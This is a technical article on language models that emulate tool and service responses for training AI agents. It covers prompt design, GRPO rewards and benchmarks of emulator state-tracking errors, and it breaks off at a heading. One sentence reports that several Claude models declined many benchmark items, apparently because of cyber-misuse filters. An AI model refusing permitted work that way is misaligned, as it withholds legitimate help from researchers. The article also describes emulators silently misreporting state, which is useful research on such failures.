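# Language models that emulate tool and service responses in agent training

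## What a tool emulator is and why agent training uses one

A tool emulator is a language model that writes the response a piece of software would have returned, without running that software. Developers use emulators mainly to train AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by calling outside tools such as search engines, databases and booking systems. An agent learns to use tools by calling them many thousands of times, and real services are often too slow, too expensive or too risky for that. The emulator therefore receives the agent's calls instead and returns text in the format the real service would use.

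### The agent loop

Training starts from a task, such as "book a room for Friday night for under 150 euros". The agent receives the task and a schema for each tool, which is a written description of what the tool does, which arguments it takes and what its responses look like. The agent then writes a tool call, a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The environment (everything outside the agent that reacts to it) returns a response, and the agent reads it and decides on its next call. This continues until the agent gives a final answer or reaches the turn limit. One complete attempt is called a rollout. At the end of a rollout, a program or another model assigns a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.

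Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, treat this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decision-making in which the agent receives observations but never sees the full state. They reward only the finished rollout, not individual calls.

Suppose a small hotel service has three tools. `search_rooms` lists available rooms and their prices, `book_room` reserves one, and `cancel_booking` releases it. The service stores four fields. One room remains, it costs 120 euros, and the guest has 500 euros in the account.

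| Stored field | At the start | After `book_room` | After `cancel_booking` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Balance | 500 | 380 | 500 |
| Booking list | empty | B1 | empty |
| Log | empty | booked B1 | booked B1, cancelled B1 |

A successful booking changes all four fields, though the agent may see only a short confirmation with the number B1. A cancellation restores three of them and adds a second line to the log. While B1 is active, any further call to `book_room` must fail.

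`book_room` also has a free-text argument, `notes`, for requests such as a late arrival. The real service only stores the note as a string. An emulator receives the note in the same text as its instructions.

### What the emulator predicts

The four stored fields make up the hotel's state. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, describe the behaviour of a real environment with a formula that amounts to

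$$(o_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) \sim P_{\text{real}}(\,\cdot \mid a_t, s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's action (here, a tool call) and $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that comes back. The sign $\sim$ denotes a draw from a probability distribution, which allows for services that respond partly at random. Their formula for a language model in the same position amounts to

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim M_{\theta}(\,\cdot \mid a_t, h_t, d)$$

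Here $M_{\theta}$ is the language model with parameters $\theta$, $d$ is a written description of the environment, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the history of observations and actions so far, and the hat marks a prediction.

The state no longer appears on either side of the formula. The real hotel looks up how many rooms it has left, but the emulator has to work that out from the description and the history. Sometimes it can. If `search_rooms` reported one free room and a booking then succeeded, the emulator can infer that a second booking must fail. But if the agent calls `book_room` straight away and the description gives no room count, nothing determines the right response, and the emulator can only produce a plausible one. Some changes also leave no trace in the observations. In an example from Long and colleagues, an agent deletes a file called report.txt and the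 terminal prints nothing informative, yet a later attempt to read the file should return an error. The emulator has to infer the deletion from the agent's command alone and account for it in later responses.

Each prediction also becomes part of the history the emulator uses to make the next one. If it invents a room price of 90 euros at the second turn, the room should still cost 90 euros from the third turn on.

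A language world model predicts the next text observation from the history and the latest action. Developers can use one to emulate tools for training, and an agent can use one to plan by consulting predicted outcomes before it acts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover planning in their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*. A developer can build an emulator by prompting a general-purpose model with instructions, without further training (a prompted emulator), or by fine-tuning a model for the prediction task (a dedicated simulator).

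A hand-written mock is code in which a developer has scripted the responses. It behaves predictably but takes human work for every tool. With generated executable code, a language model writes the program once, and the program then computes each response and keeps the state. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), for example, a model designs a database and a set of Python functions that operate on it.

### How agents learn from rollouts

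The simpler of the two common training methods is supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to imitate recorded rollouts. Training raises the probability that the agent assigns to each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the recorded calls and answers, given everything that came before. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) train only on the agent's own tokens, so the agent sees tool responses as context but does not learn to write them. An emulator's mistakes can still affect the agent, because the recorded calls and answers depend on earlier tool responses. If an emulated hotel booking service confirms a room that is no longer available, the recorded agent thanks the guest and stops, and the agent in training learns to do the same when it should have tried another date.

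Developers filter the rollouts they record with a tool emulator before training on them. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, generated tens of thousands of training examples with a tool simulator that updates a stored state after each call. A language model judged every rollout against criteria written for the task, and the company fine-tuned only on the successful ones. For coding and software engineering, it added real sandboxes that execute the code, citing the limited fidelity of simulation.

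In imitation learning, an agent trains on examples that someone else produced or that it produced itself before training began. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own attempts, and training adjusts it according to their rewards. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much fresh attempts matter on mathematics problems. They fine-tuned one model on correct answers sampled from its starting version and another on correct answers sampled from its current version during training. The two did about equally well early on, but the second was clearly better later. The problems involved no tool services, so the result applies to agents only by analogy, but it helps explain why so much recent agent training relies on live interaction. Live interaction also demands more of the environment, which must answer new, unrecorded calls as the agent makes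 them, whereas a developer can generate a fine-tuning set once and inspect it.

The same paper introduced the method that much of this work uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts one task $G$ times and the attempts earn rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. The advantage of attempt $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

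All of the agent's tokens in an attempt share the same advantage. Training makes them more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the agent, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline instead, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would need.

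Suppose four attempts at the hotel task earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Now let the emulator wrongly confirm a booking in the second attempt, so that the rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0. The advantages are then +1, +1, −1 and −1. The false success has moved from −0.58 to +1, and the genuine one has lost over 40 percent of its weight. (These figures use the population form of the standard deviation. The sample form gives somewhat smaller numbers with the same signs.)

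When all attempts in a group earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the method, explains. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions that the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong, because their rewards vary little. If an emulator's error makes one of eight attempts succeed when all should have failed, that attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, so even a rare error can have a large effect on tasks the agent cannot yet do.

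A language model may also assign the reward. With a real hotel database, a program can check after the rollout that the booking list contains one booking at the right price, but a purely emulated hotel has no such list. Li, Inan and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write the tool responses and then judge from the transcript whether the agent had completed the task, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. A judge working from the transcript can mistake a false confirmation for evidence of success.

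### Why developers emulate real services

Reinforcement learning can require many tool calls because the agent attempts each task repeatedly. The DeepSeek researchers, for example, sampled 64 answers to each mathematics question. An agent that attempted the hotel task 64 times, with ten calls per attempt, would send the booking system 640 requests for one task in one round of training. In *GTM*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate that a typical web search takes two to three seconds and that training may need millions of interactions. They give 100 queries a minute as an example of a rate limit, and at that rate a million calls take about a week. Many services also charge for each call, and developers have to write an interface for every tool and repair it whenever the provider changes something.

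Public services are unreliable as well. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested the interfaces in a large public collection, and only 44.4 percent of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the tool was unavailable, and some because authorisation was missing. In training, such a failure can give a correct call a reward of 0, which teaches the agent to avoid that call.

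Training agents on live systems would still be difficult if every call were free and instant. An agent early in training tries many different actions, which on a live booking system would cause real cancellations and charges. Many of the systems that companies want agents to operate are also internal, with no public copy to practise on. Long and colleagues consider a system whose code and data are unavailable but for which records of past interactions survive. Those records are enough for a language model to imitate the system's behaviour, but often not enough to rebuild the system.

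Saving money is a weaker reason to use an emulator than it first appears, because the emulator needs computing power of its own. Tang and colleagues trained on eight graphics processors and used four of them to run the model that simulated the environment. Li, Inan and colleagues let o4-mini read up to 60,000 tokens of context, and a prompt of that length could easily cost more than the call it replaces if the real service is cheap. Ren and colleagues chose a small model of 1.5 billion parameters to keep simulation fast and affordable. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) explicitly sets cost aside and argues from scale and control, meaning that a developer can instruct an emulator to produce rare errors or incomplete results.

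All of this assumes that an agent can learn something useful from responses that are not true. Tang and colleagues argue that it can. When an agent learns to call a weather tool, they write, the reported temperature in Seattle matters less than whether the agent picks the right tool, passes the right city and date, reads the returned fields and answers consistently with them. That is persuasive for a single lookup. The hotel example is harder because the lesson often depends on the hotel's state. An agent that never encounters a full hotel has no chance to learn what to do about one, however well-formed the confirmations it reads. Tang and colleagues ask for feedback that is "reasonable and consistent", but staying consistent over many calls is much harder for a language model than producing a believable weather report.

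### From emulated APIs to language world models

Researchers began using emulated APIs (application programming interfaces, the channels through which programs call a service) to generate training data in 2023. *ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) took short descriptions from a public list of APIs, had a language model expand them into full documentation, and then had language models play the user, the assistant and the tool. This produced 3,938 examples covering more than 400 tools, without needing the tools to work. In the same year researchers built ToolEmu, an emulated sandbox for testing whether agents do dangerous things, without real consequences. Benchmarks began using emulators in 2024, when Guo and colleagues used one as a fallback for tools that had stopped responding. Researchers began using emulators in reinforcement learning in 2025. The first were prompted models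 such as o4-mini, and by December Ren and colleagues had a small dedicated simulator whose training data covered over 20,000 tools. In June 2026 the Qwen Team presented language world models trained from an early stage to simulate environments, on more than ten million recorded interactions. In October 2026 Long and colleagues returned to models without special training, but gave them a library of rules and examples drawn from recorded interactions and a stored state to update after every call.

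## How a prompted model answers a tool call

Each call to a prompted emulator passes through five steps. Software around the model first assembles a prompt. The software or the model then checks the call's format and arguments. Next, the model decides whether the call succeeds and writes a response. Finally, the software cleans and validates the response before the agent reads it. Many emulators combine the middle steps in one model call. At each step, information in the prompt determines part of the outcome, and the model has to guess the rest.

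### Assembling the prompt

*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes a system prompt with five parts. The Qwen Team uses it with a dedicated simulator, but the layout suits a prompted model too. The published example simulates a Linux terminal. The task description is an instruction to predict the terminal's exact next state. The action space defines what the agent can do, here sending keystrokes. The initial state lists the operating system, installed packages, free disk space and working directory. The demonstrations pair commands with their output. The simulation instruction sets conditions for one rollout, here an installation that must fail because the disk is full. The parts can conflict. In this example, the initial state lists 41 GB of free disk space but the simulation instruction specifies only 2 GB, so the model has to follow the instruction.

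A five-part prompt for the hotel might look like this, with the history and the new call at the end:

```
Task description: Act as the booking service of a small hotel.
  Return only the JSON that the service would return.
Action space: book_room(date, guest, notes) returns status,
  booking_id and price, or an error.
Initial state: Friday 2026-12-11 has 1 room left at 120 euros.
  Guest G1 has 500 euros. There are no active bookings.
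Demonstration: book_room("2026-11-20", "G7", "") returns
  {"status": "confirmed", "booking_id": "A9", "price": 95}
Simulation instruction: none
History: none
Call: book_room("2026-12-11", "G1", "Arriving around 11 pm")
```

Prompts vary widely in length. The Qwen Team had an AI agent draft templates, test them against real recordings and revise them over ten rounds. Twelve parallel runs produced templates ranging from about 30 to about 1,100 lines.

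Emulator prompts differ in the information they give the model. The prompt in the *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), which describes a dataset for training agents, contains only the function's description, the call, and an example of the output format. It includes no history or stored state, so the model cannot tell whether an earlier call already booked the last room. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark for planning trips for several people, adds examples of real calls. These show the model which fields a response contains and what values are typical, but not what the service would return for this particular call.

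Simia-RL, a reinforcement learning system by Li, Inan and colleagues, prompts o4-mini with the task's rules, a recorded conversation for reference, the conversation so far and the agent's latest message. Under the same prompt, o4-mini also plays the customer when the agent is waiting for a person to reply.

*PhGPO* (Li, Cai et al., 2026) trains agents on long sequences of tool calls and uses an emulator for the responses. The emulator's prompt includes the task, the user's request, the tool's name and description, the arguments and a truncated history of recent calls. If the agent supplied no arguments, the prompt lists the expected argument names and leaves the values to the emulator. Truncating the history keeps the prompt short, but the emulator can't see whatever was cut.

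### Checking the call

Checking a call against the tool's schema is enough to catch some mistakes, such as a missing argument or text where the tool expects a number. In Simia-RL, Li, Inan and colleagues use the language model even for these. They instruct it to check that the agent has put the call between the required tags and written valid JSON, and to return an error message if either check fails. *SynthTools* (2025), a framework for generating artificial tools, uses a parser to check the tool name, required arguments and types. A language model then checks whether the arguments are consistent with each other and with the stored data for the task.

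*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division. It is an emulated environment in which an agent can rehearse a sequence of calls before making them for real. Fixed rules reject missing arguments, arguments the schema does not define, wrong types and out-of-range values. A language model then looks for semantic errors, which are arguments with the right form but the wrong content, such as "Seattle" where the tool expects a country, or a negative age.

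Zhang and colleagues measured the validator's accuracy on calls that GPT-4o wrote for single-call tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. Calls that passed the benchmark's test counted as correct, and human annotators sorted the failures into syntactic and semantic errors. The validator accepted every correct call and rejected every syntactic error. It rejected 71 percent of the semantic errors with GPT-4o as the checking model, 69 percent with GPT-4.1-nano and 63 percent with Qwen-2.5-7B.

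The validator flagged no correct calls as faulty, and it caught all of the syntactic errors and 63 to 71 percent of the semantic ones. (The paper uses "true positive" for a correct call that the validator accepted.) The prompt probably contributes to this imbalance, because it instructs the model to accept an argument whenever it is uncertain. An agent trained against such a validator would rarely see an error after a correct call, but about a third of its semantic mistakes would get an ordinary response. The test covers only mistakes that GPT-4o makes, and a weaker agent early in training would make others.

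The booking call in the hotel prompt passes both kinds of check. If the agent had left out the date, a simple rule would have caught the omission. A booking for a Friday in the past is harder to catch because the date is well-formed, and the model can reject it only if the prompt indicates today's date.

### Deciding whether the call succeeds

A valid call can still fail because the hotel is full or the guest cannot pay. Neither applies in the example, because the initial state includes one free room at 120 euros and a guest with 500 euros.

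When stored data bear on a call in *SynthTools*, the model has to deduce the current state and derive the response from it. Otherwise, the model generates realistic output that fits the schema. Li, Inan and colleagues do something similar for OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. Their emulator receives the task's test data and returns a true-or-false success field with a description of the result.

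When the relevant facts are missing, the developer's instructions determine how the model responds. Zhang and colleagues tell the model to invent realistic data if the agent looks up something that the state does not contain. They also tell it to let calls that create, change or delete something succeed unless that would contradict earlier responses. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, has roughly the opposite default. According to ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the emulator records what the agent creates during the session and returns a "404-style error" if a later call asks for something that was never created.

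Suppose a guest wants to cancel booking B7, and the prompt doesn't mention it. The cancellation succeeds under Gecko's rules, but under ADK's rules the agent reads that the booking does not exist. Either result could be wrong, because the guest may have made the booking before the session began or may have mistyped the number.

Whether the prompted model returns a valid output or an error can also affect the reward directly. In *PhGPO*, the agent earns 0.5 points for a step if the emulated output is valid and shows no error, and loses 0.5 if it shows an error or the call times out. GRPO computes the advantage from a total that includes these points.

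### Writing the response

For the hotel call, a good response would be:

```
{"status": "confirmed", "booking_id": "B1", "price": 120}
```

The model can derive the status and the price from the initial state, but it has to invent the booking number, which a real service would take from its own counter. This does no harm as long as later calls accept the number. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model to derive identifiers from the arguments, so that different calls get different numbers and identical calls get the same one. That helps with repeated lookups but suits bookings less well, since two separate bookings with identical arguments should have different numbers.

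Simia-RL's emulator first looks for a related result in the reference conversation and includes it if there is one. Otherwise, it generates something reasonable from the call's arguments. In a published example, the agent requests an airline customer's profile, but the profile is not in the reference conversation. In its reasoning, the model draws on the customer's reservation and the airline's policy, then plans to fill the other fields with plausible data. The resulting profile's street address, 123 Main St, New York, and its example.com email address both look like placeholders.

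This method should work best when the agent makes the same calls as in the recorded conversation. Reinforcement learning encourages the agent to try other calls, and more of the data returned for those is invented. Li, Inan and colleagues ran o4-mini at a temperature of 1.0, so it sampled words at random from its predicted probabilities. Two attempts at the same task can therefore receive different details for the same call, yet GRPO compares their rewards as if the conditions had been equal. *GroupTravelBench* instructs its emulator to give similar results for similar arguments, but a model can reliably match an earlier invention only if its prompt contains that invention.

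### Cleaning and validating the output

Language models often add an introduction or formatting that no real tool would return. Li, Cai and colleagues instruct their emulator, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, to write only the tool's output. Their software then removes common explanatory prefixes and markdown formatting. If the model fails altogether, the software can return prewritten outputs instead.

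The emulator also decides when a rollout should end. When it judges that the calls so far have completed the user's request, it adds an end marker on a separate line after the tool output. The software stores this decision separately and removes the marker so that the agent never sees it. The software also strips old markers from the history before the next call, presumably so that the emulator does not copy them. Combining the two jobs avoids a second model call, but it means that the model that invents a tool result, such as a booking confirmation, also judges whether the task is finished.

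The agent toolkit Strands Agents checks each response against a schema that the developer writes for the tool's output (Strands Agents, *Tool Simulation*). For `book_room`, this check would catch a missing booking number or a price written as "about 120 euros". It would accept a price of either 95 or 120, because both are numbers.

### The same call without the initial state

If the initial state is missing from the hotel prompt, the model might return this:

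```
{"status": "confirmed", "booking_id": "B1", "price": 95}
```

Every format check still passes. The model has taken the price from the demonstration, and nothing in the prompt supports the confirmation.

| Question | With the initial state | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is a room free? | Yes, one | Guess |
| What does it cost? | 120 euros | Guess, perhaps copied from the demonstration |
| Can the guest pay? | Yes, from a balance of 500 | Guess |
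| What is the booking number? | Invented | Invented |

A refusal because the hotel is full would fit the shorter prompt just as well. So would a price of 160 euros, which exceeds the user's limit of 150 and should make the agent look for another room. The agent would learn something different from each response.

The Qwen Team writes that a "sufficiently detailed" initial state substantially constrains the expected response. A description that gives a room count but no account balance, for example, doesn't determine whether a payment succeeds. Strands Agents suggests describing a private database by its summary statistics. This would keep invented hotel prices in a realistic range, though the model still wouldn't know the price of any particular room.

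Zhang and colleagues give some evidence of how much the missing data matter. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers and can reach the company's databases only through tools. Without rehearsal, GPT-5-mini completed 57.0 percent of the airline tasks. Rehearsing in Gecko with every tool emulated raised this to 59.5 percent. When the lookup tools queried the real database and Gecko emulated only the tools that change it, the figure was 65.0 percent. For the shop tasks, the three figures were 73.5, 75.2 and 78.5 percent.

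The airline set has 50 tasks with four runs each, so full emulation gained only five successes in 200 runs, which could easily be chance. Real lookups added another 11 and also helped more than full emulation in the shop. The experiment tests the emulated responses only indirectly, because it measures how useful the rehearsal was to an agent that then worked with real tools.

### Splitting the work between components

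Gecko has four components that handle calls. The argument validator and the response generator do the work described above. A state estimator drafts an initial state from the task description and the tool schemas, then updates it after each call. It can also save invented lookup results as facts so that later responses are consistent with them. A feedback generator turns the task into a checklist, checks it against the state and the calls, and gives the agent feedback on what remains. The agent can then try again from the same starting state.

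Zhang and colleagues tested the emulated responses indirectly, by asking whether a language model judge could still tell successful attempts from failed ones. The judge recognised 96.7 percent of the successes with real tools and 91.3 percent with emulated ones. It recognised 87.5 percent of the failures in both conditions and mistook the rest for successes. The tasks came from a part of the Berkeley benchmark that supplies its starting data, so the emulator had to guess much less than it does in the hotel example when no initial state is given.

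Zhang and colleagues also merged all of Gecko's components into a single prompt. On the Berkeley benchmark's multi-turn tasks, GPT-4o scored 61.0 percent without Gecko, 72.0 percent with it and 58.0 percent with the merged prompt. On the airline tasks, GPT-5-mini scored 57.0, 65.0 and 53.5 percent in the same three conditions. They conclude that a single prompt is insufficient for emulation.

That conclusion may be too broad, because most of Gecko's benefit seems to come from the feedback. Removing the feedback generator lowered the multi-turn score from 72.0 to 61.5 percent, close to GPT-4o's starting score. Removing the state estimator lowered it to 68.0 percent, and removing the validator lowered it to 70.5 percent. The merged prompt may therefore have failed mainly because its feedback was poor, and the comparison doesn't show whether it also produced worse tool responses.

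### Emulation in agent toolkits

Several agent toolkits now include emulators. ADK's version is experimental. It intercepts a call and first checks whether the developer has specified a fixed response or error for it. If not, a language model writes a response, provided the developer has turned this on for the tool. Tools without simulation settings run normally. Developers can, for example, make payment calls fail 30 percent of the time or delay a response by up to two minutes. They can also supply a database snapshot as the initial state.

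In Strands Agents, a developer writes a function with a name, a description and typed arguments. The toolkit never runs the function's body. A language model answers the call using the input and output schemas, the arguments and the current state, which includes recent calls. Related tools can share one state, so a thermostat and a temperature sensor can refer to the same room. By default, the toolkit keeps the last 20 calls for each state and drops the oldest first.

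LangChain has a similar component that emulates all of an agent's tools unless the developer specifies which ones to emulate. All three toolkits offer emulation as a way to test or evaluate agents, not to train them. A developer who reuses one for reinforcement learning still has to supply the initial state and a reward.

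## Invented facts and wrong updates within one response

An emulator can make three kinds of error when it answers a single call, even if the response is well-formed and the prompt contains everything the model needs. The response may include a false fact, such as a room price of 95 euros when the hotel charges 120. Its fields may contradict one another, as when `search_rooms` returns a room count of zero and a list with one free room. The emulator may also return a correct message but record the wrong change, for example by confirming booking B1 and leaving the count of free rooms at one.

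These errors differ in how easily a developer can catch them. A simple rule can find the contradiction, because both fields are in the response. Finding the false price requires the hotel's own data. The wrong update doesn't appear in the response, so the developer has to compare the emulator's stored state with the state the real service would have reached. The agent can't make that comparison because it receives only a normal confirmation, and it can detect a problem only if a later call depends on the change.

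### Scoring the message and the state separately

In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models get the message right and how often they get the state right. They started from 191 small services in EnvScaler, a project that automatically generates environments as executable code. One manages mutual funds, for example, and another checks login codes. GPT-4o-mini acted as the agent and made at most 30 calls in each service, while the researchers recorded the stored data before and after every call. They then selected 400 calls from 167 services.

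For each sample, the model under test receives the complete state before the call, the call itself and the tool's code. An ordinary emulator often has to infer the current state from the history, but here the model only has to work out what the code would do. It returns a message $\hat{o}$ and a list of changes $\hat{\Delta}$, each of which adds, modifies or deletes one stored entry. The evaluation software applies the list to the old state:

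$$(\hat{o}, \hat{\Delta}) = f_{\theta}(s, a, c), \qquad \hat{s}' = \mathrm{Apply}(s, \hat{\Delta})$$

Here $s$ is the state before the call, $a$ the call, $c$ the code and $f_{\theta}$ the model. Running the code gives the true message $o$ and the true new state $s'$. The two metrics are

$$\mathrm{FM} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{o} = o], \qquad \mathrm{CM} = \mathbf{1}[\hat{s}' = s']$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Feedback Match (FM) requires the predicted message to equal the real one exactly. Config Match (CM) requires the whole predicted state, which the paper calls the configuration, to equal the real one. Neither gives partial credit.

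A successful `book_room` call changes all four of the hotel's stored fields: the room count, the balance, the booking list and the log. Four possible outputs would score as follows:

| Emulator's output | Feedback Match | Config Match |
|---|---|---|
| Correct message, all four changes | 1 | 1 |
| Correct message, log entry missing | 1 | 0 |
| Correct message, only the balance changed | 1 | 0 |
| "Room booked for 120 euros" as plain text, all four changes | 0 | 1 |

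The output without the log entry gets three of the four changes right, yet it scores the same as the output that changes only the balance. The missing entry may never affect the agent, because none of the hotel's tools reads the log. But if the reward program checks the log, the agent gets a reward of 0 for a correct booking.

### Correct messages with wrong states

The test covered seven models: DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M2.7 and GLM-5. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among them.

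| Changes to the stored state | Samples | Feedback Match | Config Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, call fails | 20 | 15–95% | 100% |
| None, call succeeds | 80 | 65–84% | 99–100% |
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 10–96% | 22–50% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 12.5–81.5% | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 8–74% | 4–28% |

Every model reached a Config Match of 99 or 100 percent on the 100 samples in which nothing should change, but a model that always returned an empty list of changes would also get 100 percent on those samples. On the 300 samples in which something should change, scores ranged from 10 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 23 percent for Qwen3.5-397B.

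On the same 300 samples, five of the models matched between 64 and 82 percent of the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 matched only 12 and 21 percent, at least partly because of formatting. They often returned just the inner text, such as "Security not found", without the success flag and structure that the real service puts around it.

Liu and colleagues consider silent failures, in which the message matches but the state does not, the most dangerous. They report that 50 to 64 percent of the failures by DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on samples with three or more changes were silent. Their own breakdown by number of changes implies a higher share on samples with three to six changes: about 61 percent of failures for Gemini, 70 percent for GPT-5.4, 75 percent for DeepSeek and 79 percent for GLM-5. The published range fits silent failures as a share of all samples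 with three or more changes, including those the models got right. On either reading, when these four models failed, they usually gave the agent no hint that the state was wrong.

The researchers suggest that Claude and MiniMax might be safer for a pipeline that monitors messages, since their errors are more often visible. That seems doubtful when the visible error is a missing success flag. Both models also dropped the flag on calls where they got the state right, so a missing flag is weak evidence that the state is wrong.

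### Why more changes lead to more failures

The researchers call the drop in Config Match the "state-change cliff". To study it, they built a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because a call with five changes has five chances to fail. The last column below shows what Config Match would be if each change independently had a 68 percent chance of being right, the rate for a single change.

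| Changes | Config Match, range across models | Average of the seven models | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53–81% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 35% | 46% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 23% | 31% |
| 4 | 11–19% | 16% | 21% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 4% | 14% |
| 6 | 3–9% | 6% | 10% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 19% | 6% |
| 12 | 0–10% | 5% | 1% |

Between two and four changes, the models do somewhat worse than independent errors would predict, so the decline looks steep but not sudden. At five changes they do much worse. At seven they do better than predicted, so the number of changes can't be the whole explanation.

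Liu and colleagues found that the recovery in their original benchmark occurred because nearly all the large updates that models got right were repetitive. One call blocked ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, for example, and the model only had to repeat the same entry with a new date each time. In other successful updates, the model overwrote many fields of a single record with values taken directly from the call.

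The call `verify_otp`, which checks a one-time login code, makes only five changes, but they affect three parts of the state and each needs its own value. All seven models failed to emulate it correctly, though six returned the correct message. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM-5 each updated three of the five fields but missed the verification flag and the time of verification. GPT-5.4 predicted no changes.

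Models are especially prone to leaving out new records. The call `return_equipment` should update four fields and add a log record, but five of the six models described in the paper omitted the record. GPT-5.4 updated all four fields correctly and created the record, but under the wrong key. Across the failures with three or more changes, models omitted newly added items in 68 to 79 percent of the cases that contained any, so the missing log record in the hotel example is a typical mistake. A model can often read a changed field from the request, but it has to follow the code to the end to learn about a log record.

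### False facts despite a complete prompt

Some models contradicted information they were given. In one sample, the agent tries to mark a task as completed, and the supplied state lists the task as "in progress". Nothing blocked the update, but DeepSeek-V3.2 returned an "already completed" error, Gemini reported an unmet dependency, and MiniMax reported that the task couldn't be found.

In another sample, the agent submitted three wildlife observations made about 11.6 days apart. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates made within one minute. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for invalid latitudes, although values such as 38.75 are valid. The code contains no rule that would reject these calls. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models fall back on what such software usually does, and many real systems check for duplicates and invalid coordinates. Claude and MiniMax accepted the observations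 but stored wrong values for them.

Models also invented additional objects. When asked to analyse one Japanese stock, Toyota, DeepSeek reported that it had analysed two and added a complete set of figures for Sony. The paper classifies this as a logical inconsistency, but the message and the state agree, and neither matches the request. A check for contradictions between the two would not have caught the error.

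### How well the result holds up

Exact matching is too strict for values nobody could predict. The code for `verify_otp` stores the current time, which appears in neither the supplied state nor the code. Qwen3.5-397B identified all five changes in that sample and failed only because its timestamp was 34 seconds off, an error that would not matter for most training purposes.

Timestamps and other values generated at run time don't explain most of the failures, however. Liu and colleagues examined six of the models and found such values in 23 to 28 percent of their failures on samples with three or more changes. Even if all of those failures counted as successes, the models would get at most about 30 to 42 percent of these samples right, because many of the responses contained other errors.

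Small sample sizes are a problem mainly for the highest numbers of changes. The original benchmark has only five samples with nine changes, six with eleven and four with twelve, so a single sample can move a score by 17 to 25 points. The larger set doesn't have this problem. With 100 samples, Gemini scores 81 percent for one change (95 percent interval 72 to 88) and 5 percent for five changes (about 2 to 10). This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

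The main results come from models that answered without extended reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Config Match on the samples with changes ranged from 19.0 to 24.7 percent. DeepSeek gained the most, rising from 10 to 19 percent, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7. Reasoning helped Claude much more with its messages than with the state. Its Feedback Match rose from 12 to 61 percent, but its Config Match only from 17.3 to 19.7. (A model with 4 billion parameters that the researchers fine-tuned for the task scored slightly higher overall than the general models, though it also failed on most calls with many changes.)

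The benchmark does not measure how much these errors harm an agent, because the researchers did not train agents on the faulty responses. It also requires an explicit list of changes. An emulator that works only from the conversation never writes such a list, so a wrong update becomes an error only if a later response reflects it. The scores therefore apply most directly to emulators that store a state and let a language model update it.

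### Newer models

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several released after those in the earlier benchmark. In each of the 1,632 items, a model is given a history of actions and responses and must predict the response to one more action. The researchers executed that action to get the correct answer. GPT-6 Astra answered 49.6 percent correctly, and Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1 percent. Four Claude models declined many items, apparently because of filters against cyber misuse, so their scores are a weaker measure of their ability.

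Of the 22,431 incorrect answers, 53 percent contained at least one value that contradicted the real one. Another 23 percent only left out fields or added unsupported ones, and the rest had no separate fields to compare. Five of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, returned valid JSON at least 99 percent of the time when the item called for it. Most of their failures were well-formed responses with the wrong state, which a format check would have accepted.

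The models succeeded on 43.5 percent of the items in which the action changes nothing and on 5.1 percent of those in which it also affects things that it doesn't name. This looks like a second state-change cliff, but the evidence for one is weak. Nearly all the items in the low-scoring group are long audits that depend on events many turns earlier, and the researchers classified them by design without measuring the change. On the 638 items where they did measure it, success showed no steady trend:

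| What the action changes | Items | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 552 | 43% |
| One thing it names | 18 | 49% |
| Several things it names | 44 | 37% |
| Something it does not name | 24 | 52% |

Saban and colleagues show that wrong values remain common in newer models, but they can't separate the effect of a large update from the difficulty of tracking a long history.

### Comparing responses with real recordings

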